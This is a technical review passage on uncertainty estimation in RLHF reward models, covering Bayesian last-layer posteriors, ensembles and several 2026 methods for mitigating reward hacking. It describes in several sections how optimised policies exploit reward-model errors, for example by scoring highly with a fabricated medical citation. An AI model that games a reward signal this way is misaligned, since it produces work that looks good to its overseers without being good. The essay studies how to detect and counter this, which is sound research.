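Bayesian REX, which inferred rewards from ranked Atari games, used the same likelihood and also froze every layer except the last. A game's embedding serves as its feature sums, and one matrix product again gives a policy's average score under every sampled weight vector.

A typical language model with 8 billion weights has 4,096 features, compared with 64 in the Atari network. Developers also have more data, often tens of thousands of comparisons instead of 66, but a large dataset can still fail to cover some directions in feature space.

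Fine-tuning makes the posterior too narrow, by an amount that is hard to measure. Cercola and colleagues trained the last two layers of their network, about 6 million weights, on the comparisons, but their posterior covers fewer than one in 10,000 of those weights. They therefore used the same comparisons twice, first to learn the features and then as if they were new evidence about how to weight them, so the posterior leaves out the uncertainty about the features.

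Comparisons based on a game score are consistent, but human annotators disagree with each other. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer short answers, 40% always prefer long ones, and 10,000 different people each judge one pair. The fitted advantage of short answers is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Its posterior standard deviation is only 0.02, even though 0.41 doesn't describe any annotator's preference.

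Finally, the developers optimise a policy against the score, which changes which errors matter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores without doing what people want, as a case of making decisions with a misspecified model. A reward model that predicts well on the responses annotators saw can predict badly on those the optimised policy writes. Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good, and errors in the frozen features shift each one's score by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average error is zero for a response picked at random, but the highest-scoring response is overrated by about 1.6. A last-layer posterior does not include this error.

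### An unfamiliar response with familiar features

Suppose a reward model has two features and a unit prior (λ = 1). In each of 400 training comparisons, the responses differ by 1 in feature 1 and not at all in feature 2. Annotators choose the response with more of feature 1 in 73% of cases, so the fitted weight on feature 1 is about 1. Each comparison adds 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.2 to the first diagonal entry of H, bringing it to about 80 with the prior included. The second diagonal entry stays at its prior value of 1. The standard deviations of the two weights are therefore 0.11 and 1.

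Now compare two new responses with a reference answer.

| Difference from the reference | Mean difference in reward | Standard deviation | Lower 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in feature 1 | 5 | 0.56 | 4.1 |
| 5 in feature 2 | 0 | 5 | −8.2 |

The posterior is rightly uncertain about the second response. The responses in each comparison had the same value of feature 2, so its effect on reward is unknown, and a cautious system would avoid the second response or ask an annotator about it.

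A third response cites a medical study that does not exist. None of the training responses did that, and the network gives this one the same features as a well-sourced answer, with feature 1 higher than the reference's by 5 and feature 2 equal to the reference's. Its lower quantile is therefore 4.1, the same as the good answer's. With 40,000 comparisons of the same kind instead of 400, the standard deviation would fall to 0.056 and the lower quantile would rise to 4.9, so more data of this kind would increase the system's confidence in a response that cites an invented study.

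*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises uncertain responses when choosing the best of several. According to the paper, such a penalty works only if uncertainty is small for typical responses and large for atypical ones. The response that differs in feature 2 meets this condition, but the invented study does not.

The posterior can also look too wide. If two responses both have a value of 5 in feature 2, the reward of each has a standard deviation of at least 5, but feature 2 adds no uncertainty to the difference between their rewards. *RewardUQ* computes an interval for each response separately and compares the ends of the intervals, as if the two reward estimates could be wrong in opposite directions. This is safe, since the uncertainty of a difference never exceeds the sum of the two uncertainties, but it can make a clear choice look doubtful.

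### Testing the uncertainty itself

In an early test, Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles of small language models, with 117 million to 1.3 billion weights, on human comparisons of summaries. The members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model, but each had its own randomly initialized last layer and its own random half of the data. In the first experiment, the algorithm could request labels for 4,096 of 92,858 comparisons. Requesting the ones on which the members disagreed most was no better than choosing at random.

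To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth, so that they could measure an ensemble's actual error. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions. The correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variance in error. They suspected that the members were too similar because they had all started from the same model.

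The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. When it gave a choice a probability of 70%, it was right about 70% of the time. However, calibration on average does not show whether the errors are concentrated. If a model gives 70% to each of 1,000 comparisons and gets 700 right, it is calibrated whether the 300 mistakes are scattered or all involve the same kind of response. If they all involve the same kind, optimising a policy against the score can lead it to produce more responses of that kind.

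*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, tested four methods on much larger models, with up to 32 billion weights: an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, an ensemble of eight lightly fine-tuned copies, dropout, and the last-layer Gaussian. The researchers trained the models on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons. Their main score goes up for correct predictions with non-overlapping intervals and down for wrong ones.

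The last-layer Gaussian scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods that use a frozen language model did much better when that model had already been fine-tuned as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. This makes sense because a last layer can only reweight the features it receives. Gains diminished as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

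The intervals were usually well calibrated, with an average error below 0.04. But this measure counts only intervals that miss the observed frequency, so an interval from 0 to 1 for every comparison would get a perfect score. The main score guards against such useless intervals by giving no credit for overlapping ones. Neither measure tests the tail that a performance bound depends on.

The width of the last-layer intervals also depends heavily on choices made for convenience. To save computation, *RewardUQ* drops the factor p_i(1 − p_i) from H. Because that factor is never above 0.25, dropping it at least halves the standard deviation in directions with plenty of data. As printed, the formulas also use the average loss to fit the weights but the total loss to compute H. With 62,000 comparisons, this makes the prior 62,000 times weaker in H than in the fit. The reported intervals extend half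 a standard deviation either side of the mean, so they would contain the true reward only 38% of the time even if the posterior were exactly right. The methods can still be compared fairly, even though the intervals are not 95% intervals.

### Asking better questions

Cercola and colleagues used their posterior to choose which responses to compare. They generated several responses to each prompt, drew a weight vector from the posterior, and took the response with the highest score under it. They chose the second response by mixing two rules, one favouring a high score and the other favouring the response whose chance of winning was most uncertain. A parameter α between 0 and 1 controlled the mix, and at α = 1 only the score counted. The language model was very small, with 70 million weights, and another reward model took the place of human annotators.

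After 1,400 comparisons, the best mixture (α = 0.5) predicted 59.7% of new preferences correctly, compared with 56.1% for random pairs, averaged over three runs. In a single run with 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. These results are more encouraging than Gleave and Irving's, perhaps because the method could compare newly written responses, while theirs had to choose from a fixed collection, which they had warned might understate the benefit.

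The gain in the larger run is only weak evidence about the value of the uncertainty estimates, though. The best setting was α = 1, which ignores uncertainty when choosing the rival. Choosing the most uncertain rival (α = 0) gave 58.7%, less than half the improvement from α = 1. Both rules use the posterior to pick the first response, so the experiment does not separate the posterior's contribution from the benefit of comparing strong responses. Cercola and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train a policy on it.

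### Changing the features instead

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to get better features from the network. Their model represents each response as a list of factor strengths θ and computes the reward as θ·Φ, where Φ is a list of weights shared by all responses. The entries of both lists are non-negative, and the priors push most of them towards zero. The network outputs a distribution for θ, and variational inference fits all parts of the model jointly.

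Trained on 40,000 comparisons with a 2-billion-weight language model, this reward model predicted 74.2% of new preferences correctly, against 68.8% for an ordinary one. On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the two scored 83.6% and 70.3%. The correlation between length and score also fell, from 0.488 to 0.123, on comparisons in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted.

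Length is a good example of a stand-in feature, so this result is directly relevant to specification. The remedy also has a drawback. No factor can count against a response, so a dangerous error can lower the reward only by weakening a good factor.

Duan and colleagues also used the reward model to train an 8-billion-weight chatbot with reinforcement learning. Two experts compared its answers to 50 prompts with the answers the chatbot gave before this training. One preferred the new answer in 52% of cases and the old one in 42% (26 against 21), a difference that could easily be chance. The other preferred the new answer in 50% and the old one in 20%. The comparison did not include a chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model, so it does not show whether one would have done as well. The main experiments measure accuracy, bias and win rates, but not how often the posterior's intervals contain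 the true value.

As with AVRIL, the fast variational method for demonstrations, the analyst must choose the prior's weight by hand, and this choice affects how confident the model becomes. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) analyze this effect for their own model, which outputs a distribution over the probability that one response is preferred. They prove that, for each observed choice, the training loss has a unique minimum, at which the model's confidence is finite. With a uniform prior, the chosen response has a probability of 2/3 at that minimum if the prior's weight is 1, and 11/12 if the weight is 0.1. The theorem implies that the model should not become certain after one observation, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the performance of a policy.

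### How far the reward would have to change

In April 2026, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took a different approach that needs no posterior. A common training method has the policy write several responses to each prompt and subtracts their average score from each one's score. The result is called the advantage, A_j. If it is positive, training makes the response more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. Ono and colleagues ask how far the last-layer weights would have to move before the sign changed. The answer is

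Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

where h_j is the response's embedding and h̄ is the group's average. They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j. If a response scores 0.6 above average and its embedding is 3 away from h̄, Δ_j is 0.2. With ε = 0.1, it counts half as much as usual. With ε = 0.3, its weight is −0.5, so training pushes the other way.

The tests of this method, SignCert-PO, used a larger model in place of the true reward. That model labelled the training comparisons and later judged the finished policies. The table shows how often that model preferred the policy's response to a human-written one.

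| Task and model | Before training | Ordinary training | UWO | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
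| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

UWO penalises disagreement among three reward models, and BSPO changes how the reward model is trained. On the instruction tasks, ordinary training made both models worse than they had been at the start, which is reward hacking. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. (Several of the other methods' figures come from a single run.)

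AdvPO, a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues, is the closest of these to a last-layer posterior. It builds a matrix much like H from the training comparisons and optimizes the policy against the worst plausible reward. It did clearly better than ordinary training in four settings, about the same in one and worse in one, so the last layer's uncertainty contains useful information. But on the instruction tasks it only restored the models to about their starting performance.

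Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the win rate under the stand-in for the true reward, which a real developer could not do. SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty. When β_KL was 0.001, a tenth of the usual value, the true quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

The certificate covers only changes to the last-layer weights. Ono and colleagues prove that Δ_j is at least as large as the corresponding first-order distance when all the network's weights can change, so it is the more optimistic of the two. It also has the same blind spot as the posterior. Δ_j can't exceed the length of w, and it reaches that maximum when a response differs from the average exactly in the direction the reward model favours. In the two-feature example, with the reference as the average, the answer with the invented study gets the highest possible certificate, 1, while an answer that differs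 by 5 in both features gets 0.71.

### Raising or lowering the score of uncertain answers

When a reward model gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, a developer has to combine them into one number for training. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (June 2026) that two reasonable ways to derive this number give opposite corrections.

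For a known reward r, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective makes each response exp(r/β_KL) times as likely as in the original model, up to a common factor. One Bayesian treatment interprets exp(r/β_KL) as the probability that the response is "optimal" and averages it over the uncertain reward. This is equivalent to training on an effective reward of

β_KL · log E[exp(r/β_KL)] = μ + σ²/(2β_KL)

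where the right-hand side is for a Gaussian. The exponential gives more weight to the possibility that the response is excellent than to the possibility that it is terrible, so uncertainty raises the effective reward.

The other derivation has an adversary who can replace the reward distribution with a worse one, at a cost of β_KL for each unit of KL divergence. The result is

−β_KL · log E[exp(−r/β_KL)] = μ − σ²/(2β_KL)

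Suppose a familiar answer has a mean reward of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. With β_KL = 1, the first treatment scores them 3.1 and 4.0, so training favours the unfamiliar answer. The second scores them 2.9 and 0, so training favours the familiar one.

The increase comes from treating exp(r/β_KL) as a probability, which Bayes' rule alone doesn't require. The KL penalty does not depend on the reward, so averaging the whole objective over the posterior replaces r with μ, as in the theorem about the mean reward. Ono and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their setting, where replacing each advantage with its posterior mean doesn't change the policy update. A developer who adds a posterior to a reward model and then trains on the posterior mean therefore gains no protection against reward hacking.

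Hahami and colleagues show that several existing rules are special cases of the pessimistic formula. As β_KL grows, the formula approaches the mean, and as β_KL shrinks to zero, it approaches the lowest score in an ensemble. UWO's variance penalty is the formula's Gaussian case with an adjustable coefficient. Hahami and colleagues recommend setting that coefficient to 1/(2β_KL) so that it doesn't need tuning.

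The reduction in reward could be very large in practice. At β_KL = 0.01, the value Ono and colleagues mostly used, a standard deviation of 0.5 would lower the reward by 12.5. The Gaussian version can also score a response far lower than any of the reward models does. If eight of ten models give a response 3 and two give it −1, the exact formula with β_KL = 0.2 gives −0.7, while the Gaussian one gives −4.9. Hahami and colleagues allow the adversary's coefficient to differ from β_KL, but this reintroduces a parameter to tune.

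Their paper is purely theoretical, and they stress that the correction depends on an accurate σ. If σ is half as large as it should be, the penalty is a quarter of its proper size. With an ensemble of five, the estimated variance typically has a relative error of about 71%. For the invented study, σ is too small, so neither formula much changes its ranking against the well-sourced answer.

### The guarantees one by one

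The table lists what each guarantee requires and how it changes in a large reward model with a last-layer posterior. "Size" means the problem is too big for the theorem or the computation. "Specification" means the true reward or the way people choose lies outside the model.

| Guarantee | Small reward class? | True reward in the class? | Correct choice model? | Solvable planning problem? | In a large reward model |
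|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best policy for the mean reward has the lowest expected loss under the posterior | No | No | No | Yes, once | Holds, though training only approximates that policy |
| PolicyWalk reaches the posterior rapidly | Yes, with very small rewards | No | No | Yes, repeatedly | Fails: size |
| The value-at-risk bound, an upper quantile of loss, limits the true loss | No, if sampling is feasible | Yes | Yes | Yes, for every sample | Fails: size and specification |
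| One matrix product gives a policy's return under every sampled reward | No, but the reward must be linear in fixed features | No | No | No | Holds only as a computation |
| BROIL's robust optimisation finds the best mix of average and tail return | No, but it needs a finite list of states | Only to protect against the true reward | Only to protect against the true reward | Yes, as one linear programme | Exact solution fails: size. Protection fails: specification |
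| The query bound: PAC-EIG reaches its target after a finite expected number of questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails: size and specification |

The failures of size are often repairable. PolicyWalk's theorem doesn't carry over, but because the last-layer posterior is log-concave, sampling it is a much easier problem than sampling rewards on a grid with 1,000 states. (This applies only to the last layer. A posterior over all the weights of a network has many peaks.)

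Planning also becomes easy if the system chooses from a short list. Suppose the language model writes 16 responses to a prompt. For each sampled weight vector, the system can score all 16 and subtract the score of its chosen response from the highest score. An upper quantile of these differences is Brown and Niekum's bound on loss, except that it compares the choice with the best of the 16 rather than the best possible response. With 4,096 features and 1,000 samples, this takes about 66 million multiplications, which a graphics processor can do easily. BROIL's linear programme also becomes small, since it only assigns probabilities to 16 responses.

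This kind of repair cannot fix the query bound if each word or part of a word counts as an action. The bound includes the number of actions raised to the seventh power, so a vocabulary of 50,000 contributes a factor of nearly 10³³. The theorem could apply if the actions were a short list of responses, but only with a finite set of prompts and annotators who all choose as the model assumes.

More computation does not fix a failure of specification. With the list of 16, the bound on loss would be exact for the posterior but would still give the invented study a loss of zero whenever that study tied for the best score. The last-layer class contains only weighted sums of the features that training happened to produce, and there is no reason to expect what people want to be exactly such a sum. Letting all the weights vary makes the class much richer, so it is more likely to contain a reward close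 to the true one. But the posterior then needs cruder approximations, and its width far from the data depends on a prior over billions of weights that nobody can interpret as beliefs about what people want.

Disagreement among annotators is also a form of misspecification. If 60% of annotators want short answers and 40% want long ones, no single reward function describes everyone's preferences, and someone has to decide whose loss the bound should limit.

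### A bound that still needs testing

None of these 2026 systems reports a bound on policy loss or return together with a count of how often the bound held. *RewardUQ* tests intervals for comparisons but trains no policy. Ono and colleagues measure policy performance, but their certificate concerns the sign of an update. Hahami and colleagues derive a pessimistic reward but run no experiment.

Ono and colleagues' set-up could be used to run the missing test. A researcher would draw new comparisons, label them with the larger model, train a reward model and a policy, and compute the 5th percentile of the policy's improvement over the original model. The researcher would then use the larger model to check whether the policy had really improved. Scores from the two reward models are on different scales, so the simplest claim to check is that the improvement is above zero. After many repetitions,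 the researcher could count how often the bound was positive for a policy that had become worse, as happened with ordinary training on the instruction tasks.

One of their training runs with a 1-billion-weight policy takes about four hours on eight graphics processors, so 100 repetitions would take a little over two weeks, plus the time to train the reward models. Unlike the grid-world tests, this test would not draw the true reward from the class that the method searches, because the larger model has its own features. It would still leave out disagreement among annotators, since a single model would supply all the labels.
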